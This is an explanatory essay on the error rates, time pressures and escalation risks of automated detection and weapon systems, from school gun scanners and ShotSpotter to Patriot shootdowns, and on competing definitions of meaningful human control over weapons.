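Attackers try to deceive the software, which can make it less accurate than it was on test images. An attacker who learns that the gate gun fires at vehicles travelling above 60 kilometres an hour will drive at 50. The detection rate then collapses, but the false alarm rate stays the same because the gun still fires at harmless drivers who speed.

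An average error rate can also hide large differences between groups. Suppose a system has a false-alarm rate of 0.1% overall, but 0.55% for a minority that makes up a tenth of the population and 0.05% for everyone else. A harmless member of the minority is then eleven times as likely to face armed police. The American standards institute NIST reported in 2019 that false-match rates in face recognition often varied between demographic groups by a factor of 10 to 100 or more. Even if error rates are equal, people scanned every day will face more false alarms than people scanned once a year.

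The last problem is ground truth, the record of who was actually hostile. If an army attacks 100 people, 40 of them harmless, and afterwards counts all 100 as hostile, it will report a precision of 100% when the true figure is 60%. Misses are also hard to count when no one investigates the people the system did not flag.

### Weapon scanners and gun-detecting cameras

Evolv, a Massachusetts company, makes scanners that people walk through without emptying their pockets. In November 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission brought a case alleging that Evolv had falsely advertised how well the scanners detected weapons and ignored harmless items. Under the proposed settlement, Evolv could no longer make unsupported claims, and certain schools could cancel their contracts. Blad reports that Evolv admitted no wrongdoing and gave 65 school districts the option to cancel, which five took.

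The case concerned which advertising claims Evolv could support and did not produce an independent error rate, but it drew attention to a known miss in Utica, New York. In 2022, according to Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* (2026), a student there carried a hunting knife in his backpack through the scanners and later, police say, attacked a classmate with it. The school replaced the scanners with metal detectors. Evolv's scanners have also found real weapons, including a loaded gun in a student's backpack in January 2025.

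Independent testers have had little access to this technology. The ACLU, a civil-liberties group critical of it, says Evolv refused to sell the security publication IPVM a scanner for accuracy tests. In another account, the ACLU says IPVM found Evolv's scanner better than metal detectors at ignoring keys and phones, but worse in some other respects.

An IPVM headline describes a Maryland school customer as satisfied despite a false-alarm rate of 250:1. If that means 250 false alarms for each real weapon, only 0.4% of alarms were true. Under the threshold rule, the school could reasonably be satisfied if it considered a missed weapon at least 250 times as bad as an unnecessary bag search. The same ratio would be intolerable if each alarm brought police with drawn guns, as a camera's alarm did at Kenwood High School, also in Maryland.

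Image tests of gun-detection software count a miss only when there is a gun in the picture, so they can't measure how often an attacker's gun is out of view. On 22 January 2025, a student at Antioch High School in Nashville fired ten shots in 17 seconds, killing another student and then himself. The school had gun-detection software from Omnilert, which told Undark that the student had not shown the gun in view of any camera running the software. If one attacker in three shows a gun to a working camera before shooting, software that detects 90% of visible guns will detect 30% of attackers.

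Even visible guns can be hard to detect. *Accurate and Efficient Two-Stage Gun Detection in Video* (2025) lists the main obstacles as the small size of a gun in the image, poor video, obstructions, and similar objects at odd angles. On 31 August 2022, a Californian school district (EUSD) ran its own trial, with armed officers walking in front of its cameras. EUSD's *Omnilert Gun Detection* records that one car-park camera produced no detections. The tester thought this understandable for an officer who was far away with a rifle, but not for another who had drawn his weapon. The trial was small and the software tested is now four years old, but there is little independent work to compare it with. Beidi Dong, a criminologist at George Mason University, told Undark that the algorithms work well from a scientific standpoint but that nobody yet knows how well they work in the real world.

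Evidence on false alarms is no better. In Fortune (2019), an executive at the company Athena said a newly installed system might raise two or three false alarms per camera per day, so staff at a school with 100 cameras would have to dismiss 200 to 300 a day. Some companies employ people to check each image first, but this does not remove every error. Jacobs's *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet* describes a false alarm from ZeroEyes, whose analysts are supposed to confirm each detection. ZeroEyes has published little about its error rates. In November 2026, TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* reported that another school had switched off a detector that kept mistaking everyday items for guns. Some errors were to be expected there because the school was helping to train the product.

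### ShotSpotter

ShotSpotter uses microphones around a city to detect gunfire. Software classifies each bang, and an employee of SoundThinking, the company that runs the system, reviews the recording, usually within a minute. The police receive an alert if the reviewer thinks it was a gunshot. SoundThinking (2026) counted 200,876 alerts in 2025.

The New York City Comptroller's 2024 *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight* compared gunshot alerts with what officers found at the scene. The auditors counted a shooting as confirmed if there was evidence such as shell casings, video, a victim or a witness. In the eight months they sampled from 2022 and 2023, officers confirmed between 8% and 20% of alerts. The auditors chose the months by judgement and do not claim the results apply to other periods.

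Of the 940 alerts in June 2023, officers confirmed 122 as shootings and found 47 to be something else, such as firecrackers. They could not tell whether the other 771 were shootings. The share of true alerts that month was therefore between 13%, if none of those 771 was a shooting, and 95%, if all of them were. Officers spent about 427 hours on the alerts they did not confirm. In its reply, published by the New York City Comptroller, the police department argued that a lack of evidence is not proof that no crime occurred. That is correct, but the department also could not show that most of its alerts were real.

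The contract required a score of at least 90%, which the city calculated as

alerts / (alerts + known shootings without an alert)

False alerts raise the company's score because they are added to both the top and the bottom of the fraction. In January 2022, ShotSpotter sent 102 alerts in Manhattan and failed to report 20 shootings, for a score of 84%. Another 78 alerts, all false, would have raised the score to 90%. The New York City Comptroller's *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal* says the contract gave the company a significant incentive to over-report. In terms of the threshold rule, the contract set C_F to zero, so the company's best threshold was also zero.

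The score also left out shootings that neither ShotSpotter nor anyone else reported. Known misses clustered in Manhattan, so protection was unequal between districts. The company blamed noise and dense buildings. The audit gives no error rates by racial group.

There is still a case for the system. For 33 of the 122 confirmed shootings, no one called the emergency number, and officers reached alerts an average of 98 seconds faster than emergency calls about outdoor gunfire. According to Newsday, the company said the auditors had used the wrong metrics and should have looked at awareness of gunfire, rapid response and lives saved. Those benefits are part of C_M, and a city could decide that they justify many wasted trips. It would still need to know how many trips are wasted and what happens to the people officers meet when they arrive expecting a gunman.

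Results from Detroit are similarly low, although the measure is different. In *Detroit Is Spending Millions on Gunshot Detection Tech*, Ramjee and Wong (2026) examined 5,853 alerts up to November 2022. Their work is still under peer review. Police recovered a gun after 13.6% of the alerts and made an arrest after two of them. The police chief credits ShotSpotter with many solved cases, and press reports have quoted him giving two different figures for arrests in 2025, 78 and 256. Cities continue to buy such systems. In *Phoenix renews $6M contract for controversial gunshot detection tech*, Buchanan (2026) noted on 3 December 2026 that there was limited data to show that the technology is effective.

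### SKYNET

The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) reproduces slides dated June 2012 on SKYNET, the National Security Agency's search for couriers in Pakistani phone records. The slides include error rates, which intelligence agencies seldom make public. The program searched about 55 million "selectors", or phone identities, and one person may have several. The Benton Institute's *The NSA’s SKYNET program may be killing thousands of innocent people*, a summary of a 2016 commentary, counts these as 55 million people.

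The agency had seven known couriers' phones. It repeatedly hid one, trained the software on the others, and tested whether the software could find the hidden phone among 100,000 random ones. The false-alarm rate was 0.18%, at a threshold that missed half the couriers. After the agency added phones from intelligence reports containing the word "courier", the rate fell to 0.008%, though the software still missed half the couriers.

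Across 55 million selectors, a false-alarm rate of 0.18% would produce 99,000 false alarms, and a rate of 0.008% would produce 4,400. The slides do not include the total number of couriers. If there were 100, the better version, with its 50% miss rate, would have found 50 of them, and about 1% of its 4,450 alarms would have been true. Both error rates are uncertain. The 0.008% rate corresponds to just eight of the 100,000 random phones. The 50% miss rate comes from a test on seven couriers, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 90%.

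The agency also lacked ground truth. It assumed that the random phones belonged to harmless people, which was probably right for nearly all of them. Its check on the full search was weaker. Among the 500 highest-scoring selectors, 21 were already "tasked" (the agency was collecting their communications), and in its slides the agency took this as a sign of being "on the right track". Random picking would have produced fewer than one, so the software had clearly learned something, but this may have been whom the agency already suspected.

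The 2016 commentary suggested that the program might have killed thousands of innocent people. SC Magazine thought this unlikely, although experts it consulted criticised the small training set and weak testing. The slides describe preliminary findings and do not show that anyone used a score to order a strike. But the method could go wrong even among its highest scores. Among selectors that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore, the highest score belonged to Zaidan, the Al Jazeera bureau chief, and the same slide listed his employer.

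## Systems that respond faster than people can deliberate

A missile that flies at 300 metres a second and appears on a ship's radar at 20 kilometres will arrive in about 67 seconds. A car that approaches a guarded gate at 15 metres a second (54 kilometres an hour) and appears on camera at 150 metres will arrive in 10 seconds. The ship's crew and the guard have less time than that to think, because the sensors need time to find and follow the object, the weapon needs time to reach it, and a hit just before it arrives is too late.

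If *D* is the distance at detection, *S* the shortest distance at which stopping the object still helps, and *v* its speed, then

time for judgement = (*D* − *S*) / *v* − time to detect and track − time to fire and hit

The allowances in this table are invented but plausible.

| | Missile | Car |
|---|---|---|
| Time until arrival | 67 s | 10 s |
| Last stretch, where a hit comes too late | 17 s (5 km) | 2 s (30 m) |
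| Detection and tracking | 10 s | 2 s |
| Firing and hitting | 10 s | 1 s |
| Left for judgement | 30 s | 5 s |

The guard will spend one or two of the five seconds hearing the tone, looking at the screen and moving a hand.

The time left for a decision shrinks disproportionately with faster targets, because the equipment still needs 20 seconds. A missile travelling at 900 metres a second covers the first 15 kilometres in less than 17 seconds, so even a fully automatic defence would have to hit it closer to the ship. If six of the slower missiles arrive together, an officer who judges them one at a time has five seconds for each.

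A better radar may not help the ship, because the curve of the Earth hides a missile flying five metres above the sea from a radar 20 metres up until the missile is about 28 kilometres away. The army can gain time more cheaply at the gate. A second camera 200 metres further up the road would add 13 seconds. Concrete blocks that forced cars to slow to 5 metres a second would give the guard 21 seconds instead of five. The people who laid out the road therefore did much to determine how long the guard has to think.

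### Automatic and supervised air defence

The Phalanx gun has an effective range of about 1.5 kilometres, which a missile flying at 300 metres per second covers in five seconds. Its radar and computer can detect objects, use their speed and course to identify threats, fire, and correct the aim by tracking the outgoing bullets. In automatic mode, the gun does all this without anyone's approval. In manual mode, it tracks the target but fires only when a sailor presses a button. A sailor can also stop the gun from firing in automatic mode, but five seconds is hardly enough time for that, so the crew's main decision is whether to switch on automatic mode.

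An automatic response can go wrong even when the danger is real. In February 1991, Iraq fired a missile at the battleship USS Missouri, which released chaff, a cloud of metallic strips that confuses radar. According to the Department of Defense's account, the Phalanx gun on a nearby frigate, USS Jarrett, was in automatic mode and fired at the chaff. Four bullets hit the Missouri, but nobody was hurt.

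The Patriot, an American ground-based system, launches interceptor missiles at aircraft and ballistic missiles at long range. *Patriot Wars* (2017), published by the Washington think tank CNAS, distinguishes two modes. In semi-automatic mode, the computer classifies objects and recommends targets, but an operator must approve each launch, which puts a person "in the loop". In automatic mode, the system launches unless an operator intervenes, an arrangement known as having a person "on the loop".

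In both modes, the operators mostly see icons that show the computers' conclusions, according to MIT Technology Review. An icon for "missile" looks the same whether the evidence is strong or weak. An operator can call up a track's speed and height, but that takes time. The system also sends coded radio signals, known as identification friend or foe (IFF), that friendly aircraft should answer.

Course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) raise the question of why crews would use automatic mode if they knew the radar had problems. One reason is that crews have little time to decide. The slides give Iraq's Al Samoud missile a total flight time of three to four minutes, and a battery can track it for only part of that time. Another reason is that failing to launch could kill thousands of people, while the slides put the deaths from hitting a friendly aircraft at under ten. If a missed missile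 would kill 1,000 people and a false alarm would kill ten, the threshold rule favours launching whenever the probability that the target is a missile exceeds 10 / 1,010, or about 1%.

### The Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport used by civilian and military aircraft. About seven minutes later, the Vincennes fired two missiles at the airliner and killed all 290 people aboard.

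The ship had Aegis, a combat system that combines radar, computers and missiles. Navy investigators led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty compared the data Aegis had recorded with what the crew remembered. The recordings showed an aircraft climbing steadily inside a commercial air corridor and transmitting a civilian code. But crew members had told the captain, Will Rogers, that it was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards the ship.

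The F-14 label began when an operator reported a military code. The investigators thought he had probably left his equipment pointed at Bandar Abbas after the airliner had moved on, and so had picked up a reply from a military aircraft on the ground. They concluded that others in the control room unconsciously distorted later data to fit the first report. The large displays made this easier because they did not show altitude. To tell whether the aircraft was climbing, the crew had to compare successive numbers on a smaller readout.

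Fogarty's team calculated that Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between first hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire, and the gunboats took up part of his attention. David Carlson, who commanded the nearby frigate USS Sides, had no more time than Rogers, but he wrote in 1989 that he had watched the same aircraft and judged that it was not a threat. A longer interval would have helped the Vincennes crew only if someone had used it to check the altitude again.

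An automatic system with the right threat profile might not have fired, because the recorded data were correct. But a profile for any aircraft from Bandar Abbas that keeps approaching and does not answer warnings would have matched the airliner, which the crew also mistook for a threat.

### The Patriot shootdowns, 2003

In the first days of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a Patriot crew near the Kuwaiti border saw an icon for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The track was descending towards them. They launched an interceptor, which destroyed a British Tornado jet returning to base and killed both airmen.

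Britain's Ministry of Defence published a summary of its inquiry in 2004. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered many types in use around the world. The Tornado's IFF equipment was probably not working. The crew operating the system had about a minute to decide. They had been trained to react quickly and trust the system, with little attention to recognising false alarms. The board thought that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed.

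The losses assumed in the MIT slides do not fit this launch. An anti-radiation missile threatens a radar and the few people beside it. If a miss and a false alarm would each kill about two people, the threshold for firing is 50%, not 1%. A habit of firing early makes sense when the missile is aimed at a city, but it is much harder to justify when the missile is aimed at the battery.

Ten days later a Patriot battery killed Lieutenant Nathan White, an American pilot flying an F/A-18. Scharre (2018) recounts in *Army of None* how a false ballistic missile track led a headquarters to order the battery's launchers to ready status. The officers meant only to prepare for a launch, but the battery was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready, without the specific human approval that the shot at the Tornado had received.

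The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, examined both cases. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* reports that the board counted nine ballistic missiles that Patriots appear to have shot down during the invasion. With the two aircraft, that makes 11 engagements. Two of 11 is 18%, which matches the friendly fire rate that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory reported and called unacceptable.

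Even a tiny rate of labelling errors per aircraft could have produced that share, because enemy missiles were so rare and friendly aircraft so common. The board noted that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties over some 60 Patriot units, which gave the units millions of chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft.

SpaceNews reported the board's view that the system had too much autonomy and that crews should have played a greater part in choosing targets. The crew that shot down the Tornado did choose its target, but it relied on a wrong icon and on training that discouraged doubt. The board therefore also wanted changes to software, displays and training. According to an army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they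 needed to keep track of aircraft had weakened.

Poor identification of friendly aircraft was an old problem that had appeared in exercises. The board, quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*, said it was puzzled that nobody had mustered enough support to fix it properly.

An operator can also read a display correctly when the underlying data are wrong. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air defence, discusses the Vincennes and Patriot cases alongside Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, which an Iranian missile crew shot down near Tehran in January 2020, killing 176 people. Iranian investigators said that the crew had moved their launcher and failed to realign it, so the airliner appeared to be approaching from another direction when it was leaving Tehran. The operator could not reach his superiors and fired without permission. A Revolutionary Guards commander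 said the operator had ten seconds to decide.

### The Soviet false alarm, 1983

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system Oko reported one American missile launch and then four more. The Soviet Union was already on alert, as Scharre describes. Three weeks earlier its forces had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people aboard, and it feared retaliation.

Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer who had to report on the warning, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. Investigators later traced the warning to sunlight reflecting off high clouds at an angle the satellites' designers had not allowed for.

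Petrov gave interviewers several reasons for doubting the warning. He expected a real American first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, not five. He knew the system was new and did not fully trust it. Ground radar had not confirmed the launches, although missiles would have needed several more minutes to come within its range. He was also an engineer, and he believed colleagues with purely military training would have passed on the warning.

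A calculation illustrates his first reason. Suppose he had thought an attack and a fault equally likely before counting the missiles. If an attack had a 1% chance of producing exactly five reported launches and a fault had a 50% chance, the odds of an attack became 1 to 50, or a probability of about 2%. The software counted the missiles correctly given its data, but it included no estimate of how an enemy would start a nuclear war.

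Petrov had minutes to decide, while a crew defending a ship may have seconds. He could also delay judgement without losing the chance to respond, since missiles from the United States would take about half an hour to arrive. He could pass on a warning but not launch a missile, so nobody can be sure that his superiors would have ordered an attack. Most of the details come from his recollections, published after the Soviet Union collapsed. He said he had never been certain that he was right.

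### Three F-15Es over Kuwait, 2026

People also misidentify aircraft when no software has labelled them hostile. On 2 March 2026, the third day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15E fighters. All six aircrew ejected safely. US Central Command's statement, *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), attributes the shootdowns to "Kuwaiti air defenses" without specifying a weapon.

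Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reported, from unnamed sources, that suspicion over the friendly fire incident in Kuwait had moved to a Kuwaiti fighter jet. The Daily Beast's *Trump Humiliated by Allied Pilot* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal account, also based on sources, that a single pilot fired three missiles after radar showed the US jets approaching. Some commentators had quickly blamed a machine. New Lines Magazine's *A friendly fire incident in Kuwait points to the peril of AI* pointed to a Kuwaiti Patriot battery.

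A former American fighter pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the attacking pilot should first have sent an IFF signal and then, without a friendly reply, flown close enough to identify the aircraft by sight. Even a missing reply, in the former pilot's account, would not have justified an attack on aircraft that were merely flying. It is not clear whether the F-15Es had their IFF equipment on.

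The Kuwaitis had reason to be nervous, because an Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait the previous day. *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes an army report which found that radar had not detected the drone and no alarm had sounded. The soldiers had heard an "all clear" about 20 minutes before it struck. Such a failure can lead people to fire on weaker evidence the next day, which in effect lowers their threshold even though no setting has changed.

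Neither government appears to have published an investigation by early December 2026. Valduga (2026), in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*, reported in September that the inquiry was continuing, and an October update of the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) cited only the March statement on the cause. Iranian pilots have since claimed on state television that their raid caused the confusion. Binnie (2026), in *Iran conflict 2026*, considers both this claim and the single-pilot account unproven. If the early reports are right, a pilot made the error, though his cockpit instruments may have contributed.

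Friendly fire also caused one other American aircraft loss and is suspected in a second. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a returning American F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) reports that Navy investigators called the incident entirely avoidable and found a pattern of rushed training, failed equipment and miscommunication. On 4 December 2026, an F-16 went down off Oman. *Friendly Fire Believed Responsible for Downed F-16 Near Iran* (Gordon, 2026) cites sources who said another American fighter had probably hit it, though the military was still investigating.

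These cases show that a human decision does not by itself prevent misidentification. They cannot establish whether people or machines make more mistakes, because that would require knowing how many aircraft each correctly left alone.

### Lasers near El Paso

In February 2026, US Customs and Border Protection used a military laser near El Paso, Texas, against what it believed was a Mexican cartel's drone. Michigan Public (2026) carried an NPR report in which an unnamed US official said the object appeared to have been a party balloon. An official quoted in Fox News' *US military shot down party balloon near El Paso after drone suspicion* gave the same explanation.

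The balloon is the likeliest explanation of what the crew fired at, but the government did not confirm it. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy announced that the authorities had dealt with an incursion by a cartel drone. *U.S. military used laser to take down Border Protection drone, lawmakers say* (2026), an Associated Press article in the Los Angeles Times, reported that the laser had hit nothing.

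About two weeks later, the military used a laser to bring down a CBP drone near Fort Hancock, some 80 kilometres away, according to members of Congress whom officials had notified. The agencies' joint statement acknowledged action against a "seemingly threatening" drone in military airspace but did not name the owner or the weapon (Slayton, 2026, *Military shoots down Customs and Border Protection drone with a laser*). CBP had not told the Pentagon that it would be flying there, according to CBS News' *Military laser misfire downs CBP drone in West Texas*.

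Public accounts do not show whether or how software contributed to either mistake. At Fort Hancock the sensors may have correctly detected a drone, but the crew lacked the flight plan that would have identified its owner. There is also no sign that time pressure caused the error with the balloon. A balloon drifting at 5 metres a second takes ten minutes to cover three kilometres, which leaves time to make a telephone call or take a closer look.

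Such systems may still be useful. In September 2026, military officials told CBS News that a laser had brought down 11 drones in under two weeks, and that drone activity along the U.S.-Mexico border had fallen by 75% (*Drone activity at U.S.-Mexico border drops 75% after U.S. uses laser weapon*). Something other than the laser could have caused the fall, and the count does not show whose drones were brought down.

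### Automated systems that answer each other

Suppose a second army builds an automated gun across the road from the gate. Each gun fires when it detects gunfire from the other side. A lorry backfires, the first gun misclassifies the noise as a shot and fires, and the second gun correctly detects an attack. Both guns are then responding to real gunfire, although neither army intended to start a fight.

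Whether such an exchange grows depends on how strongly each side's rules require it to respond, not on how quickly it responds. If every response is *k* times as large as the one before, the *n*th response is *k*ⁿ times as large as the first shot. If *k* is 0.5, the exchange dies away. If *k* is 1.5, the tenth response is about 58 times as large as the first shot. Automated guns that take two seconds over each step would reach that level in 20 seconds. Commanders who took ten minutes over each step would need an hour and 40 minutes, and could telephone one another in the meantime. Automation therefore shortens the time in which anyone can notice the mistake.

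In a harmless example from 2011, two booksellers on Amazon used software to price copies of a textbook about flies. One program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the second set its price at about 1.27 times the first's, so each round raised the prices by about 27%. The biologist Michael Eisen watched one copy reach more than $23 million before a seller intervened. Each rule looked reasonable by itself, but neither seller had tested how the two rules would interact.

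A short exchange of this kind, involving a human pilot, occurred during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. A Patriot radar misidentified and tracked an American F-16, whose pilot then misidentified the radar as hostile and attacked it. The exchange ended there, and the U.S. Army said that nobody was hurt.

Evidence about larger exchanges comes mostly from games and markets. In a war game that the American research organisation RAND described in 2020, players used autonomous forces in an East Asian crisis, and the speed of those forces led to unintended escalation. The game illustrates one way this could happen, but a single game with invented forces is not enough to estimate how often it would.

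The stock-market crash of 6 May 2010 involved automated trading systems, and two American regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, published a joint reconstruction of it that September. A large investor had used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed traders bought many of the contracts and rapidly resold them to one another, which increased the volume and so led the program to sell faster. In one 14-second period, the high-speed firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The Dow Jones index fell by almost 1,000 points during the day.

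An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then halted trading in the futures for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to recover. The pause was too short for people to deliberate much, but it interrupted the sequence of automatic sales and gave buyers time to return. The causes are still partly disputed, since American prosecutors later charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing fake orders that contributed to the crash.

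The crash supports the claim that automated systems can, within minutes, produce a result none of their owners wanted. It is weaker evidence that a halt would stop an exchange of fire between armies. The Chicago exchange could stop every trader at once, but no comparable authority can make both armies stop firing, and an army that stops alone may leave itself open to attack. Exchanges also cancelled thousands of trades at extreme prices after the crash, but nobody can undo a missile strike. Even in the market, the regulators found that when many firms' programs stopped trading on their own, fewer buyers remained and some share prices fell further.

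## What meaningful human control means

People could have switched off the trading programs of 2010 and the Patriot batteries of 2003, so in one sense they had control. Since 2013, campaigners, diplomats and philosophers have tried to define what was missing in cases like these. Most call it meaningful human control, but they define it differently enough that the same gun can meet one definition but not another.

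### The origin of the phrase

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a British campaign group named after the article of Additional Protocol I that requires states to check whether a new weapon would be lawful. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) compared two British statements. In March 2013, a minister promised parliament that weapons would always be under human control. But a 2011 Ministry of Defence note said it would be "only a small technical step" for a drone to fire based on data from its own sensors. According to the note, this would be legal if the system could properly assess distinction and proportionality.

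Even the most autonomous weapon has someone who sets the limits of its mission, so a promise of "human control" excludes very little. The word "meaningful" is meant to exclude more. *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (Roff and Moyes, 2016) starts from two premises: most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all, and a person who presses "fire" in response to a computer's indication, without clarity or awareness, does not have control in any substantive sense.

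International humanitarian law already limited whom an army could attack and required it to take certain precautions. The group acknowledged that no rule expressly banned autonomous weapons or required a person to control each attack, and it proposed a treaty that would. It argued that a person has to make a moral judgement about when civilian harm becomes excessive, because the law has no formula for this. It also argued that the rules have force because people choose to follow them when they could do otherwise. The British government thought existing law was enough.

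The lawyer Masoud Zamani, in the Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is “Meaningful Human Control” in LAWS Regulation?* (2025), finds that the 2013 paper used the phrase in two ways, as a standard for carrying out attacks and as a test of which weapons a state may develop. An army could meet the standard by stationing an attentive guard at the gate, but the test might still forbid it to buy a gun that can fire on its own, even if nobody ever used that setting.

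Article 36 wrote of control "over individual attacks", but others soon dropped those words. UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, pointed out that the control might then be over the weapon system, its critical functions or the individual attack. The critical functions are selecting and engaging targets, and Human Rights Watch (2016) based its definition of fully autonomous weapons on them. An officer who can switch off the gate gun controls the weapon system, but doesn't control the attack on the white car unless they can decide whether that car is attacked.

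### Five accounts

Article 36 sets three requirements. The operator and the planners must have information about the target area, why the system suggested this object, the aim of the mission and the effects of the weapon. A person must start the attack by a positive action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the result. One attack may include several objects, but the group considers control lost when a weapon carries out several attacks that each need fresh thought. In 2016 Roff and Moyes expanded the list, starting with a requirement that the technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent. They also asked for timely human judgement and a chance to intervene in time.

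*Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015), a paper for the think tank CNAS, starts from how armies control their existing weapons and proposes three components of meaningful human control. First, people make informed, conscious decisions about using weapons. Second, they have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that the action is lawful. Third, designers have built and tested the weapon, and the army has trained its operators, so that the operators can control it effectively. This wording does not require a separate decision about each target, so an officer's decision to switch on a gun could count.

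The computer scientist Noel Sharkey, in *Staying in the Loop* (2016), ranked five levels of control.

1. A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack.
2. A program offers a list of targets, and a person chooses which to attack.
3. A program selects a target, and a person must approve it before the attack.
4. A program selects a target, and a person has a limited time to veto the attack.
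5. A program selects a target and attacks without human involvement.

Sharkey accepted level 1 if the person knows the situation at the time of the attack, takes an active mental part in the attack, has time to deliberate and can abort it quickly. He thought level 2 might be acceptable if the person deliberates to the same standard. At level 3 a person approves every attack, but Sharkey rejected it because of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. He expected a short veto period to make the bias worse.

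In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven adapted a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, which holds that people control an action if the process that produces it is their own and responds to reasons. Their "tracking" condition requires a system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, including facts such as whether an object is a tank. Their "tracing" condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be able to understand both what it can do and that others may justly hold that person to account for its effects. Neither condition specifies when a person must act.

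Daniele Amoroso, an international lawyer, and Guglielmo Tamburrini, a philosopher of technology, think human control over weapons is meaningful if it lets people fill three roles. As a "fail-safe actor", a person prevents a malfunction from becoming an attack on civilians. As an "accountability attractor", a person has enough control for a court to hold that person criminally responsible. As a "moral agency enactor", a person makes the decisions about other people's lives, because an artefact is not a moral agent. Amoroso and Tamburrini do not think a single level of control suits every weapon.

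Amoroso and Tamburrini's model translates these roles into if–then rules, using a slightly modified version of Sharkey's scale. The "if" part covers what the weapon attacks, where it operates and how it works, for instance whether it learns or loiters. The "then" part sets the level of human control. Levels 1 and 2 are the default, and only an international agreement can allow less human control. Amoroso and Tamburrini would consider level 4 for purely defensive systems that fire at objects such as missiles, and level 3 where people chose the targets during planning or where there are no civilians, such as on the high seas. They rule out level 5 unless the limits on time and area are so tight that a person still reliably chooses the target.

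Suppose that civilians use the road, the officer knows that the gun reacts only to speed, and the guard is trained and sees live video beside the red frame for a few seconds. The table applies each definition to the three versions of the gun at the gate.

| Account | Guard must press to fire | Guard can stop the gun | Gun runs unattended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36 | Yes, if the guard knows why the gun chose the car and will answer for the shot | No, because nobody starts the attack on this car | No |
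| Horowitz and Scharre | Yes, if the guard has enough information to judge the shot lawful | Doubtful on this road | No, because the officer cannot know who will drive past |
| Sharkey | No (level 3) | No (level 4) | No (level 5) |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Yes, if what the guard sees can change the result | Only if the guard has time to act on it | No, because the gun ignores everything but speed |
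| Amoroso and Tamburrini | No, unless states agree on an exception | No | No |

They all reject the unattended gun on this road, but for different reasons, so they would disagree if the facts changed. If the army closed the road to civilians and fenced it off, the officer might know enough to satisfy Horowitz and Scharre even with nobody in the gatehouse. Amoroso and Tamburrini could then accept a guard who approves each shot, if states had agreed to it. Article 36 would still want a person to consider each attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would still ask what the gun does when an enemy driver wants to surrender.

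The accounts also differ on the version in which a guard must press to fire, which most people would call human control. Sharkey rejects it in general because he expects people to approve too readily, and Amoroso and Tamburrini reject it unless states have agreed on an exception. In the other three accounts, the answer depends on the particular guard, the screen and the time available. That is partly a factual question, which experiments on human reviewers can help answer.

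### Tracking with nobody watching

Suppose the base has a second gun, which shoots down mortar shells over an empty, fenced field. It fires at shells that are going to land on the barracks, but not at those that will fall harmlessly in the field. It also doesn't fire when a helicopter or a person is where the bullets or fragments would go. Nobody watches it at night.

If the gun does all this reliably, it meets the tracking condition, because everything a conscientious officer would consider about a shell affects what the gun does. It also meets the tracing condition if the officer who switched it on understands how it works and expects to be held responsible for what it does. If the base later let a farmer use the field and the sensors could not detect him, the gun would fail the tracking condition without any change to its software.

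Suppose the guard at the gate sits in a windowless room with a red lamp and a button that fires the gun, under orders to press the button whenever the lamp lights. A person fires every shot, but if a driver with a bleeding passenger came instead of the bomber, the lamp would still light and the guard would still fire. The guard causes the shot without adding any reason for or against it, so tracking fails. Tracing might still succeed, since the commander who gave the order may have understood exactly what would happen.

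A shell-defence gun could also meet the tracking condition but fail the tracing condition, for example if a contractor tuned it perfectly and then went bankrupt, leaving nobody who understood it. The two conditions therefore guard against different failures, since tracking protects the people the gun could harm and tracing ensures that somebody can answer for what it does.

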